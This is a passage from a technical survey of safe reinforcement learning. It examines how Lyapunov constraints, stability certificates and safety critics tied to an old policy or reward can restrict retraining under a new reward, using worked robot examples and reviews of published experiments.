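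where $\bar C$ is the highest expected cost that any policy can incur from any state. The first term keeps $L(s_0)$ within the budget, and the second ensures that $\pi^*$ passes the test in each state. Under this assumption, Theorem 1 says that the permitted set contains a best policy, and Theorem 2 says that ordinary dynamic programming restricted to that set finds one.

The assumption is very restrictive. Its right-hand side never exceeds $1/(2\bar T)$, so two deterministic policies can satisfy it only if they are identical. In the grid experiment of the same paper, the budget is 5, an episode lasts up to 200 steps and each obstacle costs 1. Even with a baseline that never touches an obstacle, the assumption allows the best policy to differ from the baseline in at most 0.00625% of its choices in any state. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so a best policy that violates it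 may still be in the permitted set, though this is not guaranteed.

During training on the old reward, the baseline can move close to the old best policy because the method replaces the baseline after each update. A reward change can undo this, since the new best policy may choose different actions in many states. Neither optimality theorem then applies, but the chain of inequalities that proves safety still holds.

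### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a constraint cost of 1 each time it bumps a shelf and has a budget of 5 bumps per run. Under the baseline policy, it bumps a shelf once per run on average and takes 40 steps, so the slack is $(5-1)/40=0.1$ per step.

Once per run, the robot passes a junction where it can take an empty aisle or a crowded one. The old reward favoured the empty aisle, but the new one favours the crowded aisle because it rewards scanning stock. Both aisles take equally long, but the crowded one adds 2 bumps on average. If the robot always took the crowded aisle, the expected total would be 3 bumps, well within the budget.

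The certificate nonetheless forbids this at first. Taking the crowded aisle with probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the expected cost at the junction, and the rule requires $2p\le 0.1$, so the first update permits the crowded aisle at most 5% of the time. The other 39 steps also have slack, but the robot doesn't need it there and can't transfer it to the junction. The alternative that puts all the slack on the least visited state is worse because it never permits the crowded aisle unless the junction is that state.

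The fictitious charges can also block harmless behaviour. Suppose the new reward favours a detour that adds 5 steps and no bumps. The detour incurs $5\times0.1=0.5$ in charges, so the rule allows it 20% of the time. A larger budget would not help, because it would raise the slack and the charges for the extra steps by the same proportion.

### Recomputing after each update

Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration recomputes $L$ from the current policy before each update, much as one can recompute a barrier function from a filtered policy. They prove that if the first policy meets the budget, all later ones do too, and that the task objective never gets worse from one round to the next. They also prove that the policies converge when certain regularising terms are added, but not that they converge to the best policy.

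For the robot, let $p_k$ be the probability of the crowded aisle after $k$ updates with evenly spread slack. The current policy's expected cost is $1+2p_k$, which leaves a slack of $(4-2p_k)/40$. Each update can raise the probability by half the slack:

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\frac{2-p_k}{40},\qquad p_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_k=2\big(1-0.975^k\big)$$

with a cap at 1.

| Update | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 28 |
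|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded aisle permitted | 5% | 24% | 45% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Expected bumps per run | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.98 | 3 |

The lock-in lasts 28 rounds here. If the engineers never recomputed $L$, the robot would stay at 5% permanently.

However, recomputing does not always remove it, and the difficult case could plausibly arise after a change of reward. Suppose training on the old reward has used up the budget. The robot always squeezes through a narrow gap that adds 4 bumps, bringing its expected total to 5. Under the new reward, the gap is worth 1 point and the crowded aisle 10. The best policy within the budget always uses the crowded aisle and uses the gap half the time, earning 10.5 points with exactly 5 expected bumps.

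Safe policy iteration never gets there. The slack is zero, so the robot may not accept more bumps in any state than it does now. At the gap it keeps doing what it did before, because the gap still earns a point and the certificate allows it. At the junction it may not take the crowded aisle at all. The next round starts from the same policy with the same zero slack, so the robot keeps earning 1 point. Each update is the best one permitted, but a rule applied to each state separately cannot allow more bumps in one place in exchange for fewer in another.

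The outcome depends on the starting policy. From a cautious baseline that uses neither the gap nor the crowded aisle, the same procedure allots equal amounts of the constraint budget to both places, and the probabilities approach 50% and 100%. This limit just happens to match the best policy with these numbers, but unlike the old optimised policy, the cautious baseline leaves room to respond to the new reward.

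### The grid experiment of 2018

Chow and colleagues tested safe policy iteration on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent had to travel from a corner to a goal in as few moves as possible, and each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. Each obstacle the agent passed through added 1 to the constraint cost, which had a limit of 5. Planning used the exact dynamics, and all methods started from the policy that minimises constraint cost. They varied the obstacle density from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over 20 trials.

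The other methods compared included two older ones that replace the budget with a stricter constraint that is easier to handle. One divides the budget evenly over the longest possible episode and limits the expected cost of each next step to that share, which is 0.025 for 200 steps. The other uses a conservative estimate of future cost that never falls below the budget. Both stayed within the budget, but their returns remained close to the baseline's. Safe policy iteration also stayed within the budget at every obstacle density, and it clearly improved on the baseline. A third alternative, the Lagrangian method, adds constraint cost to the objective as a weighted penalty. It came near the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became dense.

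This experiment resembles a change of reward more than most do, because the first policy served one objective, the planner then optimised another, and the environment stayed the same. However, the first policy was cautious and left most of its budget unused, which is the easy case in the robot example. The experiment also didn't test the Lyapunov method with a frozen $L$. The surrogates were conservative for other reasons, so the gap between them and safe policy iteration doesn't measure how much recomputing $L$ helps.

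### Versions for continuous control

A rule for each state is impractical for a robot with continuous states and actions, since it means infinitely many constraints. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, adapted the method to neural-network policies trained by gradient steps. They discount future costs, which changes the slack to

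$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\big(b-C_B(s_0)\big)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and an unused budget of 4, the fictitious charge is 0.04 per step. An endless run has a discounted length of $1/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy, so the charges cancel out when comparing actions and no longer penalize harmless detours.

The baseline is now the policy from the previous update, and the paper offers two ways to enforce the constraint on the next policy. One, action projection, is a filter inside the policy network that moves each proposed action only as far as needed to keep the estimated extra cost, relative to the baseline's action, within the slack. To make this fast, it approximates the cost as linear around the baseline's action, which becomes less accurate for actions farther from it.

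Parameter projection instead adjusts the network's weights and averages the constraint over states sampled from the baseline's runs. For the warehouse robot, always taking the crowded aisle adds 2 at one step in 40. That averages 0.05 per step, which is below the slack of 0.1, so the averaged constraint permits it in the first update. The constraint would also let the robot offset more bumps in the aisle with fewer at the gap. However, the proof for individual states no longer applies, and the average is reliable only while the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one. Chow and colleagues show that this averaged constraint is equivalent to the one in constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method that also caps how far each update may move the policy.

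We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which version is more restrictive in practice. In simulated locomotion tasks, action projection often learned faster and with fewer violations, and the 2019 paper describes it as the less conservative of the two. In a simulated navigation task, all the algorithms ended training with constraint costs above the limit. A policy trained with action projection later drove a real Fetch robot for 500 metres around an office and avoided walls and people, but its objective was the same as in training.

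*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) replaces the projection with a penalty that grows without limit as the extra cost approaches the slack. It also caps how far each update may move the policy, because the cost estimates can be arbitrarily wrong outside the states that the current policy visits. This cap slows every change in behaviour, including changes that add no cost.

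On eleven of twelve Safety Gym tasks, at most 4% of the policies that the new method used during training exceeded the budget. For the paper's own re-implementation of action projection, between 12% and 98% did so on the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. In one driving task, 3% of the new method's policies were unsafe, against 54% for action projection, and the new method achieved 38% of an unconstrained agent's return, against 10%.

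Sikchi and colleagues found that CPO and action projection came close to meeting the cost limit mostly because of backtracking, a recovery rule that lowers the cost again after the policy has exceeded the limit. If so, the Lyapunov constraint in those runs did less than the theory suggests, both to protect the system and to lock the policy in near its baseline.

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, try to do without the initial safe policy because, they point out, nobody knows one in advance in many real tasks. Their agent estimates the probability that an action will violate the constraint, allows for its own uncertainty, and picks the safest action. The policy update still compares each new policy with the current one and limits the extra cost by the same slack, so the method reduces the need for a safe initial policy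 more than it reduces the dependence on the previous policy.

### Work since 2025 that loosens the tie

Recent methods change how much of the unused budget a policy can use in each update. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, measure the remaining budget from the current policy and let each update use at most a fixed fraction of it. With a fraction of one half, the warehouse robot could add 2 bumps in the first update, enough for the crowded aisle, if the separate cap on policy change allowed it. The barrier this creates moves towards the true limit as the policy approaches the budget. A barrier with a fixed penalty would keep the final policy some distance inside the limit and reduce its reward.

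They also warn that a policy that reaches the constraint early in training may be more likely to settle in a poor local optimum. Their warning is about training on a single reward, but an old policy that has used its whole budget also starts retraining at the constraint.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the known safe policy a smaller role. Their method, SOOPER, uses it only as a fallback. At time $t$ the system takes the new policy's action as long as

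$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<b$$

and otherwise follows the safe policy. The sum is the constraint cost incurred so far in the run. The term $\bar Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of what will follow if the system takes this action and then hands over to the safe policy.

This test compares the action with the whole remaining budget rather than one step's share of it. If we ignore discounting and model error, a robot that reaches the junction without a bump faces an expected total of at most 3, so it may take the crowded aisle on its first run.

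Wendl and colleagues prove that every training episode meets the budget with high probability and that performance converges to that of the best constrained policy. As the model of the dynamics improves, the test triggers the fallback less often, since the best policy is safe. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, well-calibrated uncertainty and a best policy that stays strictly inside the budget. It also assumes that from every state the safe policy incurs no more cost than the best policy would. An old task policy can easily violate this last assumption after the reward changes. For example, the robot that always squeezes through the gap incurs more cost there than the new best policy does.

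In the hardware test, a small race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five repetitions, the method roughly doubled that policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout. The dynamics changed between the simulator and the hardware, but the task stayed the same. The result therefore suggests that the method can move away from its safe policy, but it doesn't test a new reward.

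Methods that must keep a system within its limits throughout learning still usually require a known safe policy to start from. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, describes this assumption as standard for that setting and adopts it.

The cleanest break with the baseline comes from Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. In place of the baseline's expected cost they use $V_C^*(s)$, the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the same quantity after action $a$. The system carries a running budget $\delta$ and may take any action with $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$. After each step the budget becomes

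$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

In effect, the system starts with slack of $\delta-V_C^*(s)$, and each action uses up the amount by which its cost exceeds that of the lowest-cost action. If the warehouse robot's baseline is already the lowest-cost policy, the slack starts at 4 and the crowded aisle uses 2, so the robot can choose that aisle every time from the outset. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy that follows this rule meets the budget in expectation. The rule depends on neither the reward nor any earlier task policy, so in principle one could keep both cost functions when the reward changes and train only the new policy.

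With random dynamics, the rule is stricter than the budget because it limits the extra cost of every run, not just the average. A policy that incurs an extra cost of 6 in half of its runs and none in the others would average 3, which is within the allowed 4, but the rule forbids it because some runs exceed 4. On a small grid where the exact optimum was available, the loss of reward was slight and shrank as the noise decreased. Over 38 standard tasks, the average cost was below the limit in each of the three groups of environments.

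Those experiments trained everything on fixed datasets, with one reward per task. The method estimates the lowest achievable cost using only actions that appear in the data, and Brahmanage and Kumar note that learning from fixed data naturally keeps a policy close to the behaviour that produced the data. If the old policy never entered the crowded aisle, its records provide no basis for estimating the cost of entering it.

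## Stability certificates that depend on the goal or the reward

Chow and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to cap a cost. The older use of Lyapunov functions is to prove that a system settles at a target, such as an upright pendulum or a robot arm at rest in a chosen position. The definition of such a function depends on the target, so a new reward can invalidate it even when the dynamics and failure states stay the same.

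### A target moved from 0 to 1

Let $x'$ be the state that follows $x$ under a given policy. A Lyapunov function $V$ for the target $x^*$ satisfies

$$V(x^*)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x')<V(x) \ \text{ for every } x\neq x^*$$

For continuous dynamics and a continuous $V$, the system then converges to the target. Often $V$ falls only in part of the state space. If it falls throughout a bounded level set (all states with $V(x)\le c$), every run that starts in the set stays there and converges to the target. Such a set is called a region of attraction.

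Take a system with one state variable, $x'=x+u$, where $u$ is the control, the target is 0, and $V(x)=x^2$. The old policy covers half the remaining distance at each step, which cuts $V$ to 25% of its previous value. If a new reward puts more weight on speed, the new policy might cover 90% of the distance, which cuts $V$ to 1%. If the new reward puts more weight on saving effort, the policy might cover only 10%, which cuts $V$ to 81%. $V$ shrinks by a constant factor at each step under all three policies, so it proves that each one converges to the target.

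Now suppose the new reward moves the target to 1, and the policy halves the distance to it at each step. Starting from 0, the system moves to 0.5, then 0.75, and $V$ rises every time. $V$ equals 1 at the new target, so its minimum is in the wrong place.

A filter built on the old function would keep the system from settling at the new target, 1. Suppose the filter requires $V$ to fall to at most 81% of its value at each step, a condition that even the slow policy met. Starting from 3, the new policy moves through 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 without interference. The filter then starts to override the policy, and on the sixth step the system passes 1 and reaches 0.91. It converges to 0, the old target, whatever the new policy proposes. If the system starts at 0, it can never leave.

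Replacing the certificate is easy in this case, because $(x-1)^2$ certifies stability at the new target just as $x^2$ did at the old one. Shifting the function works because the dynamics look the same around every point, unlike those of a pendulum under gravity.

The old function is still useful if the safety constraint is only that $|x|$ stay at or below 3. The set where $x^2\le 9$ contains both targets, and $h(x)=9-x^2$ is a valid barrier function for it. A filter that keeps the system in this set, without requiring $V$ to fall, lets the new policy reach 1 and stay there. Requiring $V$ to fall would prevent this because it forces the system to converge to the old target.

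### Functions taken from the reward's own value function

For a real robot, nobody can simply write down $x^2$, and training itself is a convenient source of candidates. Express the task as a cost $\ell(x,u)$ to be minimised, the negative of a reward, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Let $J(x)$ be the total future cost under the policy. Without discounting, $J(x)=\ell(x,u)+J(x')$, so $J$ falls by exactly $\ell$ at each step and is a Lyapunov function. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it falls only where

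$$\ell(x,u)>(1-\gamma)\,J(x)$$

and a policy that pays little now and a lot later can violate this.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, repair the discounted value function in two ways. They add a correction term to $J$, and they let $V$ rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average over the next $M$ steps is lower than the present value:

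$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i)<V(x)$$

Here $x_i$ is the state $i$ steps later, and the non-negative weights $\sigma_i$ average at least 1. For example, in the system $x'=2x+u$ with cost $x^2+u^2$, the optimal policy is stable whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3. An earlier method that requires a decrease at every step can certify stability only for $\gamma$ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

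For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the candidate is

$$V(x)=|J(x)-J(0)|+|\varphi(x)-\varphi(0)|+\beta\|x\|^2$$

where $\varphi$ is a neural network and $\beta$ a small constant. The old reward enters through $J$, and the old policy enters both through $J$ and through the simulated runs on which $\varphi$ trains. The target is fixed at the origin by the form of the expression.

A new reward therefore produces a new certificate, but the old one may still be valid. In the system $x'=2x+u$ without discounting, $J$ is about $4.2x^2$. If effort becomes ten times as expensive, $J$ becomes about $31x^2$, and the best policy moves the system to $0.48x$ at each step instead of $0.38x$. Both value functions are multiples of $x^2$, so each one proves that both policies are stable. With more state variables, the level sets of the two value functions can differ in shape, and the old function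 may rise along the new policy's path. If the new reward moves the target, the old value function fails in the same way as $x^2$ did.

Long and colleagues certified policies from three training algorithms on a pendulum and from two on a cart-pole. The stability condition held in all 10,000 sampled pendulum states and all 1,000,000 cart-pole states. They also trained controllers and certificates together and verified them formally. In those tests, averaging over three steps instead of one raised the volume of the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6 for the pendulum, but only from 103.3 to 113.5 for a simulated quadrotor. Each certificate was for one reward and one target. A run that starts in the certified region may also leave it temporarily before converging, which is a drawback for safety.

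### Functions fitted to one closed loop

The region that $V$ certifies can change with the policy, even when $V$ remains valid. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as staying inside the region of attraction and calls it "a property of states under a fixed policy".

The system $x'=2x+u$ is an example. Suppose the old policy uses $u=-1.5x$, with the size of the control capped at 1. It brings the system to 0 from any start with $|x|<1$. A new reward that heavily penalizes control effort might lead to a policy whose control never exceeds 0.5 in size, which shrinks the region of attraction to $|x|<0.5$. From 0.8, the old policy moves the system to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, while the new one lets it drift to 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9. The function $x^2$ is valid for both policies near the target, but the old region includes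 starts from which the new policy fails to stabilize the system. A filter would prevent this by overriding the new policy. At 0.8, it would require a control below −0.8 to make $x^2$ decrease, and so would use more effort than the new policy.

The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues recomputes the certified region after each policy update, so it does not rely on a stale one. The theory takes the Lyapunov function as given. The algorithm looks for the largest level set in which this function decreases with high probability, given the data on the dynamics. If the region has shrunk, the engineers can return to the previous policy. In a pendulum simulation, the algorithm started from a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

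The procedure should carry over to a new reward with the same target if the engineers keep the Lyapunov function and recompute the region. The pendulum experiment did not test this, since its cost function stayed the same, and it used the value function as the Lyapunov function. To save data, the researchers also suggest keeping exploratory actions close to the current policy, but the resulting data would be of little use for evaluating a policy that acts very differently.

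Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, fit the Lyapunov function more closely to a single policy. A quadratic function has elliptical level sets, which leave out much of a region of attraction with another shape, so they instead train a neural network whose structure guarantees a minimum of zero at the origin. They label each sampled state as safe if it belongs to the policy's region of attraction and unsafe otherwise, then adjust the network until one of its level sets matches the safe states. A closer match covers more of the old policy's region, but a new policy changes the labels, so a very good fit to the old region is no advantage after retraining and may exclude states that the new policy could handle.

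### A function designed before any learning

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), the engineer uses knowledge of the physics to choose a Lyapunov function $L$ before any learning takes place. The engineer then builds a small set of controllers, each of which lowers $L$ by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$ per step outside the goal region. The learning agent only chooses which controller to use next. Starting from state $s$, the system must reach the goal region within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps (rounded up), because $L$ is positive everywhere outside that region and every controller lowers it by at least $\Delta$ per step.

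The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses. The agent may explore at random or follow a policy trained on any reward, so the guarantee still holds when the reward changes. For random dynamics, a second theorem shows that the system reaches the goal with probability 1 if $L$ is bounded and every step has at least some minimum chance of lowering $L$.

Their first test was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so it had to swing back and forth to gain energy. $L$ was the energy the pendulum still needed, and the two approved controllers added energy with full or half torque. In a later test with a simulated three-joint arm, $L$ came from a standard linear controller whose cost counted only part of the torque. The agent learned under a cost that counted all the torque beyond what was needed to hold the arm still at the goal. The function and the learned behaviour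 therefore came from different objectives, although the reward did not change after training.

The table compares agents restricted to the approved controllers with agents that had no such guarantee, averaged over 25 runs where it gives means.

| Test result | Descent guaranteed | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, mean time in first 10 trials | 25.4 s | 584 s |
| Pendulum, mean time in last 1,000 trials | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |
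| Arm, mean cost in first 10 rounds | 445 | 2,219 |
| Arm, mean cost in last 100 rounds | 320 | 284 |
| Arm, highest cost of a single trial | 2,412 | 244,510 |

The restriction raised the final arm policy's cost by about 13%, or by 6% with random disturbances. The standard linear controller alone had a cost of 434, so the restricted agent still achieved about three quarters of the unrestricted agent's improvement over that controller.

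In the pendulum task, the guarantee slows the agent down because it forbids pushing against the motion, which briefly lowers the energy. The fastest policies do this near each turning point so that the pendulum reverses sooner and spends more time moving fast, when the motor adds energy quickly. Part of the 2.3-second gap arises because the free agent could also keep using the motor in the final swing. Two agents without that advantage finished in 19.5 and 19.8 seconds. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that their restriction may exclude better behaviour. The agent is locked in to the designer's function rather than to an old policy, and more training doesn't change that.

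If the goal moved, every approved controller would still take the system to the old one, so the guarantee would work against the new task. This is straightforward to fix for the arm. Its controllers first cancel gravity and the other nonlinear forces, which makes the remaining dynamics the same around any position, so an engineer can shift $L$ and the controllers to the new goal. The pendulum's energy function can't be shifted this way, because the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum still at most angles.

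### What the recent learned versions test

Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, learn a function $L(s,a)$ of state and action from stored data. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, they penalise the network unless

$$L\big(s',\pi(s')\big)<L(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, even if an older one produced the recorded step. A further penalty pulls $L$ towards zero at the goal. The reward does not appear in the network's loss, so if training continued after a reward change, the function could follow the new policy while reusing old data. They acknowledge that data from earlier policies bring a bias, which they do not analyse.

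On a pendulum, their method reached the highest reward in the fewest steps of the five algorithms compared, over ten random seeds. On a simulated quadrotor that followed a moving reference, it learned faster than an earlier Lyapunov method and reached a similar reward. The quadrotor's state was its error relative to the reference, so the target state was always zero, and the reward did not change in either test.

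*Neural Lyapunov Function Approximation with Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (McCutcheon, Gharesifard and Fallah, 2025) comes closer to handling a changing goal. In one of its two tasks, a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal that changes from one episode to the next, and training pushes the Lyapunov function towards zero at each goal. A learned dynamics model predicts what the current policy would do from stored states, and the policy receives a bonus for visiting states where the function does not decrease. After training, the function decreased at 88.9% of sampled points around the goal, compared with 79.9% for a standard algorithm without the bonus and 76.8% for an earlier Lyapunov method. On the other task, a pendulum, the figures were 85.6%, 60.9% and 70.8%, in the same order.

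So one function can serve many targets if training includes them. The goals varied throughout training, but the experiment did not introduce a new kind of goal or a new reward afterwards. The function also fails at one point in nine, which makes it more a measure of stability than a certificate.

Only Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, changed the reward. They use residual learning, in which the policy adds a limited torque correction to a conventional controller. They train the Lyapunov function alongside the policy, and a filter adjusts any torque that would make the function fall too slowly. On a simulated arm with seven joints, training from scratch ended with a tracking error of 0.165 radians, and the filter intervened in 36% of steps.

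Cirrincione and Fagiolini then resumed training from an intermediate checkpoint in nine variants. Seven used different rewards, and two changed the friction or the assumed mass instead. All nine ended with errors between 0.178 and 0.186 radians, and the filter intervened in about 70% of steps. One variant used the same reward as the run from scratch and ended at 0.178 radians with 71% intervention, so the difference between those two runs came from the starting point rather than the reward. They conclude that the certificate had adapted to the old policy and penalised departures from it, and they advise retraining it from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes.

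A separate test on a two-joint arm makes that mechanism plausible. With the policy held fixed, replacing a hand-derived Lyapunov function with the learned one cut the tracking error at one payload from 0.397 to 0.247 radians, so the learned function alone can evidently affect the arm's motion a good deal.

The seven-joint experiment doesn't isolate the certificate's effect. The old policy and the old certificate resumed together, and both continued to train, so the policy network alone could have caused the persistence. A high intervention rate fits either explanation, since a policy trained with corrections may keep proposing torques that need them. Cirrincione and Fagiolini did not pair the old policy with a new certificate, or a new policy with the old certificate. All seven rewards also served the same tracking task, so the experiment did not test a moved target.

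## How training data tie a safety critic to a policy

A safety critic is easier to examine than the Lyapunov function in the seven-joint experiment, because its training rule shows how an old policy can affect it. The rule does not include the reward, but the old policy affects the critic through the next action in the training target and through the recorded states and actions.

### The next action and the records

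Training turns the critic's equation into a regression. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the network $Q$ moves towards a target $y$:

$$y=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{loss}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, and $I(s)$ again marks the failure states. The definition of failure fixes $I(s)$, and the dynamics fix $s'$ once the state and the action are given. A record of what a tenth of a second of coasting does to a vehicle's speed and distance therefore stays correct after a reward change. (The buffer may also hold old rewards, but the critic ignores them.)

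The next action $a'$ is different, because the engineers choose which policy supplies it, and the critic estimates the risk of following that policy. If the old policy still supplies $a'$ after retraining, the critic keeps estimating the old policy's risk, however many records the new policy adds. Switching to the new policy's action is easy to program, but it works only if $Q(s',a')$ is accurate for that action. That accuracy depends on which states and actions are in the buffer, and the old policy determined those.

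Published critics differ in which policy supplies $a'$. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) uses the action of the policy being trained, so its critic changes with that policy. *FAITH* uses the action of a separate backup policy trained only for safety.

Other critics do not use a next action. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, label each recorded state of a four-legged robot by whether the run ended in failure within the next $H$ steps. The policy controlling the robot helped produce that outcome, so the label reflects that policy's mistakes. Replacing the label requires running the robot again from the same state.

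### Pessimism, optimism and missing data

Suppose the warehouse robot sometimes approaches a shelf fast. When it does, the old policy brakes late and hits the shelf 30% of the time. The new policy, trained on a reward for speed, brakes early and hits it 2% of the time. The filter blocks any action whose predicted failure probability is above 10%.

A critic that describes the old policy perfectly gives the fast approach a value of 30% (ignoring discounting), so the filter blocks it, even though the new policy would have carried it out with little risk. The critic overestimates the new policy's risk because its estimate reflects the less skilled old policy, and more data from the old policy would only reinforce the 30% estimate.

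If the two policies are swapped, the critic underestimates the risk. The careful old policy brakes early, so its critic puts the fast approach's risk of failure at 2%, and the filter allows the approach even though the new policy fails 30% of the time. A filter that checks every step often limits the damage, because it checks the late braking separately and can switch to the careful policy while there is still room to stop.

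That safeguard does not cover repeated small risks. If squeezing past a forklift causes a collision 5% of the time, and the careful policy would never do it again afterwards, its critic assigns a 5% risk to each squeeze and the filter approves every one. A new policy that squeezes past ten forklifts per run then collides in about 40% of its runs, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$. Each 5% estimate is correct if the careful policy takes over after that squeeze, but the new policy stays in control.

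Where the buffer has no data, the network extrapolates, and its value can be wrong in either direction. Some methods deliberately push such values up. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) adds a term to the training objective that raises the critic's estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the buffer. The effect is easy to work out for a single state with a fixed target $y$:

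$$Q(s,a)=y+w\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}-1\right)$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$, $\mu(a|s)$ is that action's share of the records from the state, and $w$ is proportional to the weight of the extra term. If the current policy produced the records, the ratio is 1 and the bias disappears. After a reward change the ratio can be large. If the new policy chooses the fast approach 80% of the time and only 5% of the records contain it, the ratio is 16. A weight of 0.01 then adds 15 percentage points, so an action with a true risk of 2% gets an estimate of 17%, and the filter blocks it. This overestimate is useful during exploration, which the method was designed for, but here it penalises the new policy for differing from the old one.

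### Why a false alarm can sustain itself

A filter keeps the critic from correcting its overestimates of risk. If the critic rates a safe action as dangerous, the filter blocks it, and the robot never collects the record that would lower the estimate. The critic can still correct its underestimates, because the robot takes the dangerous action and fails, and the record of the failure raises the estimate.

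The fast approach shows how much evidence it can take to end a false alarm. Suppose the critic learns from recorded outcomes, like that of Ju and colleagues, and has no information about which policy was in control. If the new policy supplied a share $q$ of the fast approaches in the training sample, the critic learns the pooled failure rate, and the filter allows the action only if

$$0.30\,(1-q)+0.02\,q\le 0.10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ge\frac{0.20}{0.28}\approx 0.71$$

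New-policy data must make up more than about 71% of the sample. If the sample contains 1,000 fast approaches by the old policy, the new policy has to add 2,500, and about 50 of those will end in a collision. Most of the 2,500 are needed only to dilute the old records, which describe a different policy. Without those records, 46 fast approaches by the new policy with at most one collision would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10%.

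While the filter is on, the new policy adds no records of fast approaches. In a buffer of limited size, new records gradually replace the old ones until no examples of fast approaches remain. The critic's value for a fast approach is then an extrapolation.

A critic that uses next actions can sometimes escape this loop without any new fast approaches. Suppose the old policy braked early in 100 of its 1,000 fast approaches, and 2 of those 100 ended in a collision. When the critic uses the new policy's early braking as $a'$, the target for the fast approach comes from the value learned from those 100 records. The target falls to about 2%, and the filter allows the approach. If the old policy never braked early, the critic has to extrapolate the effect of early braking, and its risk estimate may stay high.

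*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows how incomplete filtered data can be, although it tests policies and not critics. In its multi-robot simulations, three agents learned to reach their goals among four obstacles with a filter in place. With the filter removed and 16 agents instead of three, those trained with two standard methods collided in every episode. According to the paper, this happened because the buffer contained no crowded near-collision states. Crowding is presumably rare with three agents, so the filter may not be the only cause. When the agents were also trained to imitate the filtered controller, 2% to 13% of the 16-agent episodes had collisions. A critic trained on the same buffer would have to evaluate crowded near-collision states without any examples of them.

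### A buffer filled by the safety policy alone

The robot-and-bag study described earlier, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, shows that a better choice of $a'$ is not enough by itself. Its critic gives higher values to safer actions and trains towards

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\big\{\ell(z),\,Q(z',a')\big\}$$

where $z$ is a compressed description of the camera images and $\ell$ is positive outside the failure states. In the standard version, $a'$ comes from the policy trained only for safety, so the critic aims at the best achievable safety, but that policy's actions are also the only ones in the buffer.

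The proposed remedy is to fill the buffer with equal shares of runs from the safety policy and the task policy. In the hardware test, a robot arm held an open bag of sweets by its closed end and carried out a fixed lifting motion. Without a filter, this motion spilled the sweets every time. With the mixed data, the filter removed the dangerous part of the motion and slid the bag along the table. With data from the safety policy alone, the filter let through erratic movements, and the sweets spilled in 20% of trials. The paper plots ten runs for each method, so this percentage is probably based on very few spills.

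A larger experiment in the same paper used a task policy that reacts to camera images, with 60 trials per method. The new filter produced safe, completed lifts in 80% of trials, compared with 38% for a filter that switches between the task policy and the safety policy. The experiment compares two filter rules, so it gives little evidence about the value of mixing the data.

The remedy also ties the critic to the task policy. In the records from the task policy, that policy chooses both $a$ and $a'$. For its actions, the critic therefore learns what happens if the task policy continues, which may differ from what the safety policy could still achieve. The paper assumes that the task policy stays fixed during training. After a reward change, engineers would probably have to generate new runs with the new policy. They could do so with little effort, because the training runs take place inside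 a learned model of the world. But that model was learned from 735 recorded trajectories, and its predictions may be poor for movements they don't contain.

### One barrier function, several controllers

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) trained neural barrier functions on fixed datasets and then used each one to filter the actions of several controllers. The dynamics, failure states and goal stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of applying one certificate to different policies, although it doesn't test a reward change.

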